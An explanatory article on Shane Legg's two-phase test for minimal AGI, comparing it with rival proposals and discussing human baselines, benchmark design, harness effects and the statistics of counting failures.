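# Testing an AI system by giving experts months to find easy human tasks it fails

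## What the two-phase test is and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine whose mental abilities are as broad as a person's. Researchers have never agreed on how to tell when such a machine exists, and the two-phase test is one proposal. It comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, who helped to popularise the term AGI. Legg described the test in December 2025 to the mathematician Hannah Fry, who presents the laboratory's podcast, in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025).

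The test starts with a suite of cognitive tasks for which the evaluators already know how well people typically do. Legg left the size open ("however many thousands of tests"). The system fails unless it matches typical human performance on every task. If it passes, a team of people gets "a month or two" to find something cognitive that people can typically do and the system cannot. They may look inside the system and do whatever else they like with it. If they find even one such thing, the system fails. If they find nothing after months of trying, Legg would say that for most practical purposes the system has reached what he calls minimal AGI.

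The standard battery is the fixed suite of tasks, which stays the same whatever the system does. Each task needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a defined group of people on that task under stated conditions. Without a baseline, nobody can say what "typical" means. The team's search is called the adversarial phase because the testers work against the system. They pick tasks they expect it to fail and can change their approach after every answer.

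Legg describes the tasks in the two phases slightly differently. For the battery, he speaks of tasks where he knows what typical human performance is, whereas testers in the adversarial phase look for something "we believe people can typically do". That belief can be wrong, so a task on which a tester has seen the system fail is only a candidate failure. It becomes a failure case once someone has confirmed that people typically do it and that the system does not.

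### Why a battery is not enough

Fry read Legg several rival definitions of AGI. One was a checklist of tasks, and another was Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of about 2,500 questions across academic subjects. Others required a machine to cook in a kitchen it had never seen, or to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Legg's main objection was that developers can perhaps build a system to do any particular set of tasks, but the system may still fail at basic things that almost anybody can do. The same objection applies to a set of several thousand tasks. The adversarial phase is Legg's remedy, since developers cannot prepare a system for a specific task that nobody has thought of yet.

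A system has minimal AGI if it can do every cognitive task that people can typically do. Failing one such task refutes the claim that a system has minimal AGI, but no number of passes proves it, because nobody has a complete list of the tasks. Legg acknowledged this in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, saying that the set is too large for anyone to write down and that a gap may exist that no one has found. A search that finds no failure (a null result) can therefore only support the claim, and how strongly depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

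A single counterexample is enough for a refutation only after someone has ruled out two possible mistakes. The testers may have overestimated how many people can do the task, or the system may be able to do it but have failed because of the tester's wording or the software around the model.

### The 2023 version and what lies behind it

The test Legg described to Patel had the same outline but far fewer conditions. He wanted a comprehensive suite of tests with known human performance on each, followed by a deliberate search for examples where humans clearly succeed and the machine fails. If the searchers could not find any "with some effort", the machine was an AGI. He set no period for the search and did not mention access to the system's internals. On that wording, it might be enough for a few sceptics to try the system through a chat window for a weekend and find nothing. The 2025 version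 partly closes that loophole, because a team with weeks to search and access to the model's internals can follow up a suspicion that an outsider would have to drop.

The later version is still a sketch. Legg said "a month or two" and, a moment later, "a few months". He didn't specify the team's size or qualifications, or how often a system must fail a task before the failure counts. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarised the proposal as months of searching with full access to every detail of the system, which is firmer than what he said to Fry.

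The weaknesses Legg listed suggest what testers might find. In 2023 he pointed to understanding streaming video and to episodic memory, the rapid learning of specific things that lets a person recall tomorrow what someone told them today. In 2025 he named learning a new skill over an extended period, as people do in a new job, and reasoning about what is in a picture. When asked which of two cars at different distances is bigger, people allow for perspective, but AI systems at the time often did not. They were also poor at counting the lines that leave one point in a network diagram. Legg saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing any of these weaknesses, and today's best models may no longer fail these particular tasks.

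The choice of people as the yardstick has a longer history. Legg's doctoral thesis of 2008 tried to define intelligence without any reference to humans. In the measure that Legg developed with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, an agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to earn in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. Simple environments weigh more: one whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Two difficulties follow, and Legg described both to Patel. No procedure can compute K in general. And the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, the "reference machine", so that a different choice of machine gives different weights and a different measure of intelligence. Nothing in the mathematics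 picks out the right one.

Legg's solution was to use human intelligence in a human-like environment as the natural reference point, since people know that it exists, roughly what it consists of and how much it has changed the world. The two-phase test also uses this reference point, but it drops the weighted sum, so strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. For example, a system that speaks 150 languages would still fail if it could not judge which of two cars is bigger.

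### Minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence

Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. He argues that a machine meeting a lower standard would still fail at things we expect of people, while a much higher standard would exclude many people whom everyone credits with general intelligence. He also describes minimal AGI as a system that no longer fails in ways that would surprise us if a person had been given the task.

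Full AGI can do everything human minds can do, including rare feats such as developing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is as general as AGI but far exceeds what humans can do. Legg admits that this definition is vague and that every definition of ASI he has tried has had significant problems. The two-phase test covers only minimal AGI. A system could pass it without ever having an original idea, just as most people never develop a new theory in physics.

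*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper that Legg wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes finer distinctions. It separates the breadth of a system's abilities from how well the system performs, and it grades performance by percentiles of skilled adults. Skilled adults are a harder comparison than people in general, so a system could match the typical person on a task and still fall short of the paper's middle grades. Reports that compare a result with "human level" therefore need to specify which group of people they mean.

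### Hassabis's panel of experts

Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, described a variant of the test earlier in 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Developers would first test the system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that humans are known to manage. They would then let "a few hundred of the world's top experts" use it for "a month or two". These would be people of the mathematician Terence Tao's standing in each subject. If they could not find "an obvious flaw", Hassabis would be fairly confident that the system is fully general.

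The search is as long as Legg's, but the amount of effort could be very different. Three hundred experts working full time for eight weeks would do 2,400 weeks of work in total, while a team of ten would do 80. Hassabis did not say that the experts would work full time or that they could look inside the system.

The two versions also require different levels of ability. Hassabis told Fridman that his definition of AGI has always been "quite a high bar", requiring the system to match all the cognitive functions of the brain, with consistent ability across the board and the powers of invention that he thought 2025's systems lacked. Leading specialists are well suited to testing for that. They are less suited to Legg's version, because a flaw that only a research mathematician would notice doesn't show whether the system can do what people typically do. Hassabis is more lenient about failures,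 however, since he asks for an *obvious* flaw, while Legg counts any confirmed failure.

Fridman replied that people have obvious flaws too, and that experts might soon take the system's feats for granted and focus on whatever it does badly. This objection also applies to Legg's version. If nine in ten people can do each of 100 tasks, and success on one task has no bearing on success on another, only about one person in 38,000 can do all 100. The real share would be higher because human abilities tend to go together. But a system that met the standard for minimal AGI, by passing thousands of such tasks and then surviving a determined search for failures, would still have fewer gaps than almost any individual.

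Hassabis agreed with Fridman that single striking achievements would also count. One would be passing a back-test in which the system is given everything written up to 1900 and must arrive at special and general relativity, as Einstein did. Another would be inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. He would look for several such achievements and still check the system for gaps in its abilities. Legg's minimal AGI does not require achievements of this kind.

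Both proposals are related to the older Turing test, in which a machine passes if a human questioner cannot tell it from a person. In later versions, the conversation lasts hours and the judges know where AI systems usually fail. These judges still look for any difference from a human, so a machine can fail by being too fast or knowing too much, whereas Legg's testers look only for tasks it can't do as well as a person.

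### The claims of September 2026

Legg's proposal might have remained a podcast remark if prominent people had not begun to announce that AGI was here. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." At the launch briefing, according to a report reproduced in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He was no more exact in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he guessed that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold for AGI. Earlier in that interview, he had praised Alan Turing for replacing an undefined question about intelligence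 with a test that someone could carry out.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, followed on 6 September. It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*; in March he had pointed to the success of the AI agent OpenClaw. On an earnings call in August, he had also said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. By Legg's definition that is not a claim about AGI, because "general" means that the ability is not limited to certain tasks. Both men also had something to sell, since Brockman's company, OpenAI, makes Astra and trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips.

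A few days later, AGI Society, which has its own journal and conference on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The society observes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. It then compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. The evidence is impressive but patchy. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that an agent has to work out without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness (the software that feeds a model its inputs and carries out its actions). With an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%. A tester who had seen only the standard runs could have reported a large gap in Astra's abilities that came mostly from the harness.

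At about the same time, OpenAI announced a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. As the AGI Society notes, abilities spread over several systems are not abilities of one system, and a two-phase test needs a single named system. The society also includes ten tasks proposed by the researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. Success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality, whereas Legg's rule makes no such allowance for failures.

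Legg did not accept the September claims, telling the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The new institute, which Legg directs with Hassabis and Google's James Manyika, defines AGI in its launch essay as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which is much closer to Hassabis's bar than to minimal AGI. The essay adds that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but predicts that those gaps will close soon. In December 2025, Legg had given minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later, as The Decoder reported. He told Fry that minimal AGI could take one year or five, and that his guess was about two. If that guess is right, someone will need a working version of the test by about the end of 2027.

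### Has anyone run it?

No laboratory or outside group appears to have published a complete run of the test as of early December 2026. Google DeepMind has outlined a cognitive framework that testers could use to choose tasks for a battery, but that is preparation for a run.

The nearest thing to an open adversarial phase began on 24 November, when Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam on the data-science platform Kaggle. The benchmark uses 544 simple everyday questions to test whether a model answers correctly every time. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that a three-week public hackathon accompanies it, with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that frontier models still fail. The hackathon gives the public the job that Legg gave an appointed team, but with less time. Participants also cannot look inside models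 whose developers keep the weights private.

All 18 models tested made at least one error across the repeated attempts and variants, according to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), although the best of them solved nearly every family of tasks at least once. It is unclear whether a model that made those errors would fail Legg's test. People also make mistakes when they answer hundreds of easy questions, so the fair comparison is with how often a typical person gets the same questions wrong over the same number of tries.

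## Passing the standard battery first

Legg's testers begin their search only after the system has matched typical human performance on every task in the standard battery. This order spares a team of experts from spending a month looking for a failure that the battery would have found. It also makes the result more informative if the testers find no failures. Testers look where they expect trouble, so a small team could easily neglect areas such as hearing or long-term memory, which a battery can cover systematically.

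Legg did not tell Fry which tasks the battery should contain. The closest thing to a plan for such a battery is a framework that Legg and twelve co-authors at Google DeepMind published in March 2026.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, resisting impulses, switching approach). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. An appendix splits the faculties into narrower abilities that a task could target. For example, memory includes remembering to buy milk when you reach the shop, and visual perception includes judging depth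 and counting objects.

The authors hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten abilities would probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. This hypothesis links the list to Legg's test, but they admit that researchers still have to gather the evidence for it. A battery built on the list could therefore include abilities that matter little for machines and omit some that matter a lot.

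The protocol has three stages. Evaluators begin by running the system on a broad suite of tasks, each aimed at a specific ability. The tasks should be private, so that no system has trained on them, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, because a quirk of format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines.

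People then do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. They chose this group because many real-world tasks rely on schooling. This choice also makes the human baseline slightly higher than it would be for adults in general.

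In the last stage, evaluators combine the task scores within each faculty and calculate the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms, which gives a profile of ten percentiles. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone. They would still want further scrutiny at the 99th percentile, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

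The claim about matching half the sample is true for each faculty separately, but not for all ten together. If the faculties were independent, a system exactly at the median on each would equal or beat only one person in 1,024 on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be larger, but most people would still be better than the system at something. If the system were instead at the 99th percentile on every faculty, at most 10% of people would be better than it at any of them.

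A profile also hides failures on individual tasks, which Legg's rule is meant to catch. Suppose one faculty has 500 tasks, and a system outperforms most people on 490 of them but cannot do the other ten at all. Its score for the faculty could still be excellent, even though any one of those ten failures would be enough to fail Legg's battery. Anyone who uses the framework for the two-phase test therefore has to keep the result for each task as well as the ten faculty averages.

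Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and the core model alone would behave differently from the system in use. They acknowledge that this is awkward, because the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became cleverer on picking up a calculator. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. The lower one came from a harness that lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Evaluators therefore need to specify the permitted harness before they run the battery.

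### The hackathon to fill the gaps

The paper presents the framework without results, and all its profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found good benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge but large gaps elsewhere, and many of the better tests are fully public. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a month-long hackathon by Google DeepMind and Kaggle to create new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with $200,000 in prizes and results due on 1 June.

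One prize for executive functions went to Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games. Its co-designer zxsimon describes a farming game in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. The player either gathers resources directly or spends several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In one run, the model Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. Its output described this as "a critical mistake", but it kept building. In a battle game, players have to discover which creatures beat which, and these matchups may reverse partway through.

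All five people who tried the battle games found them trivial, which is encouraging, but five people are too few for a human baseline. Even if only 55% of people could win such a game, five testers would all win about one time in twenty. To save computing costs, the software awards a win in the farming game as soon as a model switches to the right strategy, so the score measures whether the model makes the switch, not whether it would go on to win. zxsimon doubts that the scores predict performance on practical work. A prize-winning test of this kind is a good candidate for a battery, but someone still has to test a proper sample of people on it.

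### "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a rival scheme that does include scores. It requires a system to match the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over decades by finding which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Ten broad abilities count for 10 percentage points each, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

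| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

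The zeros for memory storage are for tasks such as recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday or the ending of a story it read last week. GPT-5 also scored zero on visual reasoning, which includes picking out a shape after it has been rotated, and on working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are now old, so the models that people now call AGI have no official scores.

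A total score is a convenient measure of progress but a poor entry condition. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage at all, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Requiring full marks would set the bar above minimal AGI, because full marks represent mastery of every area tested, which few well-educated adults have. The scheme also consists of task descriptions with examples, which anyone can grade by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a developer to train for the test, but two graders could reach different totals. A battery used to decide whether a months-long search goes ahead needs exact items and a scoring rule that both sides have seen in advance.

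The two schemes also disagree about what belongs in a battery. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the marks, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately from their ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot under generation, but Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch. A chatbot without a body could therefore pass the Hendrycks battery and fail the Burnell one. It is unclear whether Legg's word "cognitive" covers physical abilities, so whoever runs the test has to decide beforehand whether to include them.

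### What a fixed battery cannot show

Even a very large battery tests only a sample of what people can do. Burnell and colleagues give little space to touch, smell and the sense of temperature. The examples in "A Definition of AGI" are specific to English and to some cultures, and its general-knowledge questions cover only some subjects. Nobody can write enough tasks to cover every combination of faculties. Ten faculties form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and everyday activities like cooking with a friend use several at once.

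Leaked questions cause a different problem: a system that has trained on the test items, or on close copies, may pass only because it has seen them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing the questions or using new ones of the same kind. A sharp drop in score on the new versions suggests that the system had learned the original items. Private questions also help. Rojas reports that Humanity's First Exam keeps 432 of its 544 prompts private and lets anyone inspect the other 112. A much higher score on the public prompts than on equally hard private ones would be a warning sign that the model had trained on the public ones.

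Private questions can leak too, because an outside evaluator who runs a model on its developer's servers sends the developer every question. Unless the developer agrees to delete the questions and not train on them, a private battery is fully private only the first time it is used. Evaluators have to use the same battery on one system after another, so its owners need a stock of replacement tasks with human baselines already measured.

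A system can also get the right answers by a method that fails outside the test. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions". For example, a system that cannot store new memories may instead keep everything it has read in its context window (the text it can take in at once). This may work for an hour-long task, but they expect it to fail when a job depends on weeks of accumulated experience. A battery of ten-minute tasks would not detect this weakness.

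Hendrycks and colleagues regard a contortion as a sign of a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system accomplishes regardless of how it does so, although they worry that web search could turn a memory test into a search test. For Legg's purposes, an unusual method matters only if it fails on something that people can typically do. The best response to a suspicious pass is therefore to lengthen the task or change its materials, then check whether the system fails while people still succeed.

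### Fifty failures by chance

Taken literally, Legg's rule allows no errors in the testing. Suppose a battery has 5,000 tasks, each with a 1% chance of wrongly failing a human-level system. On average, the system would wrongly fail 5,000 × 0.01 = 50 tasks. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false failures is 0.99^5000, or about 1.5 in 10^22, so even a very able system would almost certainly fail the battery. For a human-level system to have a 50% chance of passing, the error rate per task would have to be about one in 7,200.

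False failures have several causes. These systems' output is partly random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. A task may be worded ambiguously or have a mistake in its answer key. The people who set the human baseline may have been unusually good. The prompt may also fail to elicit what the system can do. zxsimon describes any benchmark score as capability multiplied by the efficiency of elicitation.

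Retesting accounts for randomness in a system's performance if evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance. Letting a system retry until it succeeds is too generous. A system that succeeds at a task only 30% of the time has a 66% chance of at least one success in three attempts. It is fairer to compare the system's success rate over many attempts with the rate for people.

If people succeed on a task 90% of the time, six or more errors in 20 attempts by the system would be suspicious. But a system with the same true success rate would make that many about 1.1% of the time. If all 5,000 tasks were like this, a human-level system would trigger about 56 false alarms.

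Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the total risk of wrongly failing the system at 5%, the risk on each of the 5,000 tasks must be at most 0.05 ÷ 5,000, or one in 100,000. With 20 attempts per task, the system would then fail a task only if it made ten or more errors. That is too lenient, because a system that succeeded on a task just 60% of the time, far below the human rate, would still pass it about three times in four.

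Testing in two rounds works better. Evaluators first flag every task with six or more errors in 20 attempts, then run 100 fresh attempts on each flagged task. Because the new attempts are independent of the old, the correction has to cover only the 56 or so tasks in the second round, which allows each a risk of about 0.0009 and puts the cut-off at 21 errors in 100. If a system has a 60% success rate on a task, evaluators would flag that task 87% of the time in the first round, and the system would almost always make at least 21 errors in the second. The second round adds about 5,600 attempts to the original 100,000.

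More attempts will not fix a bad task, such as one with a wrong answer key, which even a perfect system would fail every time. People therefore have to inspect each task that survives the second round before it counts. The human success rate is also uncertain, because when 90 out of 100 people succeed at a task, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. Measuring 100 people on each of 5,000 tasks takes half a million human attempts, or nearly 17,000 hours at two minutes each, which may well cost more than running the model.

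*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups its prompts into 136 families, each with four versions of one easy task. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but passed an average of only 85.8% of families when they had to get every version right on every repeat. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). Even GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore have failed the equivalent of about ten families under a rule this strict.

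The errors appear to cluster on particular tasks, as they would if the models had specific weak spots. If passing a family takes sixteen correct answers, four for each version, and errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass only about 61% of families. The observed figure is much higher. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

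These failure rates would not carry over to an ordinary battery, because a seed prompt was kept for the benchmark only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. A battery drawn evenly from human abilities would probably produce fewer failures per task, but it would contain many more tasks.

Under a workable version of Legg's rule, a system fails the battery if it still scores below the human baseline on any task after a fresh retest and an inspection of that task. As in Legg's original rule, strengths can't make up for gaps, but a human-level system could pass.

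### When to start the search

Legg is right to put the standard battery before the experts' search for the official verdict. Until a system has passed the battery, finding another failure doesn't change the verdict, and finding none doesn't show much.

Waiting makes less sense for developers and for the people who build the battery. Several faculties still lack good tests, and people trying to break a system will come up with tasks that a committee would miss. Kelly and colleagues took their categories partly from AI mistakes that people shared on social media. Google DeepMind is running its public contest for new failures before any model has a perfect score on the exam, and the organisers expect the best submissions to shape later versions.

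If testers search for failures before the system has passed the battery, developers who learn of a failure can train the next model on that task and others like it, which makes the task less useful to the official testers. A system that is still changing may also lose the weakness, or gain a new one, before anyone confirms the finding. Exploratory searches should therefore be short and use different testers from the official ones, and confirmed failed tasks should go into the battery with their own human baselines. These searches shouldn't count towards Legg's month or two, which should start only after the developer has frozen the system and its harness and that exact version has passed the battery.

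## Writing the rule for what counts as a failure

Legg's rule for the adversarial phase is that the testers have to find something cognitive that people can typically do and the system can't. One such failure ends the test, so both sides have good reason to argue over every word of the rule. Once the testers propose a failure, each side also knows which reading helps its case. The organisers therefore have to define "people", "typically", "cognitive" and "fails" before anyone starts searching.

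A failure case is a cognitive task that people can typically do but the system fails, confirmed on versions of the task that nobody used in the search. The rule needs to specify each part of this definition with a number or a list.

### Which people

The obvious choice of comparison group is the sample of adults with at least a high-school education that Burnell and colleagues propose for the battery. Using this group in both phases holds the system to the same human standard in the battery and the search. The choice matters most for tasks that depend on schooling, such as reading a graph or working out a discount. The group must also be able to see the screen for visual tasks and be fluent in the language for language tasks.

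Existing benchmarks often use narrower groups. The human score on Baby Vision, which includes mazes and line-tracing puzzles, comes from 16 adults who all had at least a bachelor's degree, according to *VISTA* (2026). Many other benchmarks have no human score. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduced tests of answering questions about images, and found that 52 gave no human score and another 28 gave one without the number of participants.

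A tester who cites a published human score may not know who took the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, is a useful checklist. It requires evaluators to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test.

### The ARC-AGI-3 human study

The human study for ARC-AGI-3's 135 puzzle games is a good example of how to set a baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives 486. Members of the public with a range of ages, jobs, incomes and levels of education came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. Nobody told them that the games were related to AI. Each received about $130 per session, plus $5 for every game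 they solved. Like the models, they knew which actions were available but not the rules or the goal.

Participants had one attempt at each game and had never seen it before. During an earlier preview, ARC Prize had collected data from people playing online. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that it decided not to base scores on this data because some players might have practised anonymously before logging in. At the testing centre, staff prompted players to finish a game after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. People got through about nine games per session. A few participants rushed through the games with little effort, apparently because they had misunderstood the bonus, and ARC Prize discarded their sessions.

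Most of this is worth copying for Legg's test, with one addition. The organisers should write down their grounds for discarding a session before they see any results, because throwing out people who did badly raises the human success rate. ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra lists a session fee of $115, which comes to about $13 per attempted game. At that price, testing 50 people on one short task would cost a manageable $640 or so, plus bonuses.

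ARC Prize's rule for admitting a game is less suitable. About ten people tried each candidate game, and it qualified if at least two independently completed every level. Otherwise the developers reworked or dropped it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the same two-solver minimum for the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The rule supports ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve every game, but not the claim that people typically can.

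The results for the 25 public games show how much those two claims differ. Participants completed a game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Only ten of the 25 games had a completion rate of at least 50%, and only r11l had a rate above 75%. According to the technical report, the private games are even harder for people. A model's failure at bp35 doesn't count as a failure case, because only some people can complete the game.

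A panel of ten is also too small to establish whether a game is easy for people. If only one person in five can solve a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it is 62%. Even for r11l, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 72%. ARC Prize believes its study is the largest of its kind for an AI benchmark, although *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2025) collected attempts by more than 1,700 people on the original ARC puzzles. For Legg's test, the total number of participants matters less than the number who try the disputed task.

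### What share is "typically"

Legg gave no figure in his interview with Google DeepMind, but he spoke of failures that would surprise us in a person, which suggests that a failure should count only if well over half of people can do the task. If 55% of people can do a task, it isn't surprising when a particular person can't. A 55% threshold would also require the system to do many tasks that any given person would fail.

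With a threshold of 80%, a person's failure is at least unusual. Nothing in Legg's definition favours 80% over 75% or 90%, but a lower threshold gives the testers more tasks to choose from, which makes the test harder for the system. It is most important that the organisers choose the number before they know which tasks it will rule out.

### What "cognitive" leaves out

Perception has to count, because Legg's own examples of the two cars and the network diagram depend on looking at a picture.

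It is harder to decide whether failures of movement should count. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-time sceptic of AGI claims, jokes in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that "the nose-picking challenge remains unsolved", and most people would agree that this is not the kind of failure Legg had in mind. Burnell and colleagues separate deciding which action to take from executing it, and they treat control of a body as execution. This suggests a workable rule in which testers ignore failures that come only from missing or clumsy hardware, but can use any part of a physical task that can be done through a screen. For example, a system without hands wouldn't fail for not tying a shoelace, but it could fail for not noticing in a video that the shoelace has come undone.

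Burnell and colleagues call processing speed "at least partly cognitive", since it depends on how a system thinks as well as on its hardware and network connection. ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based games so that quick reflexes don't matter. In Legg's test, slowness should count as a failure only when the task itself has a deadline, such as replying in a conversation or spotting a hazard while driving. Other tasks need a generous time limit, stated in advance.

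Burnell and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. A refusal shows only what the model tends to do, so it doesn't count as a failure until testers have properly tried to get the model to do the task.

### How often is "fails"

In February 2026, the AI company Opper asked 53 models whether you should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash your car. You should drive, because you need the car there. Only 11 models gave the right answer on a single run. When the tester ran each model ten more times, five of those 11 were consistently right, according to *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that one model that had been wrong on the single run was right six times out of ten. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 89%.

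Ten runs are therefore too few, but with a very large number, a tester could show that a system succeeds 90% of the time at a task people manage 92% of the time. That difference is too small to count as a failure, so the rule needs a minimum gap between people and the system. Twenty percentage points is a reasonable choice.

Requiring a gap that size would miss some real weaknesses. Suppose people answer a type of question correctly 99% of the time and the model 93%. The gap is only six points, but the model makes seven times as many mistakes. The tester can widen the gap by making the task longer. If errors are independent, a person has an 82% chance of answering 20 such questions in a row correctly (0.99^20), while the model has a 23% chance (0.93^20). People get tired and bored, so the tester would have to measure them on the full run of 20. The longer task should also be something people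 really do, like copying out a list of phone numbers.

### One model, two scores

A model can fail with one harness and succeed with another, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. Both scores come from the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps for testing commercial models. The gap appeared at all six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories.

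These percentages measure efficiency as well as success. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level scores (1/2)² = 25% on that level. The baseline is the median number of actions among players who finished the level, so people who got stuck aren't counted. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warns that machines and humans "aren't measured on the same scale".

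OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored about 48% on the public games by the same efficiency measure. Since the semi-private games are harder, Astra may have beaten the average tester even with its score of 62.7%. Whether that score looks like a failure depends on the harness and on which people Astra is compared with.

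ARC Prize defends the standard harness mainly because it treats every company's model alike and supplies all the information a player needs, so a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. ARC Prize also worries about harnesses that contain strategies devised by people. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with and without that harness, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* report. The researchers' strategies had helped with one kind of game without making the model better at games in general.

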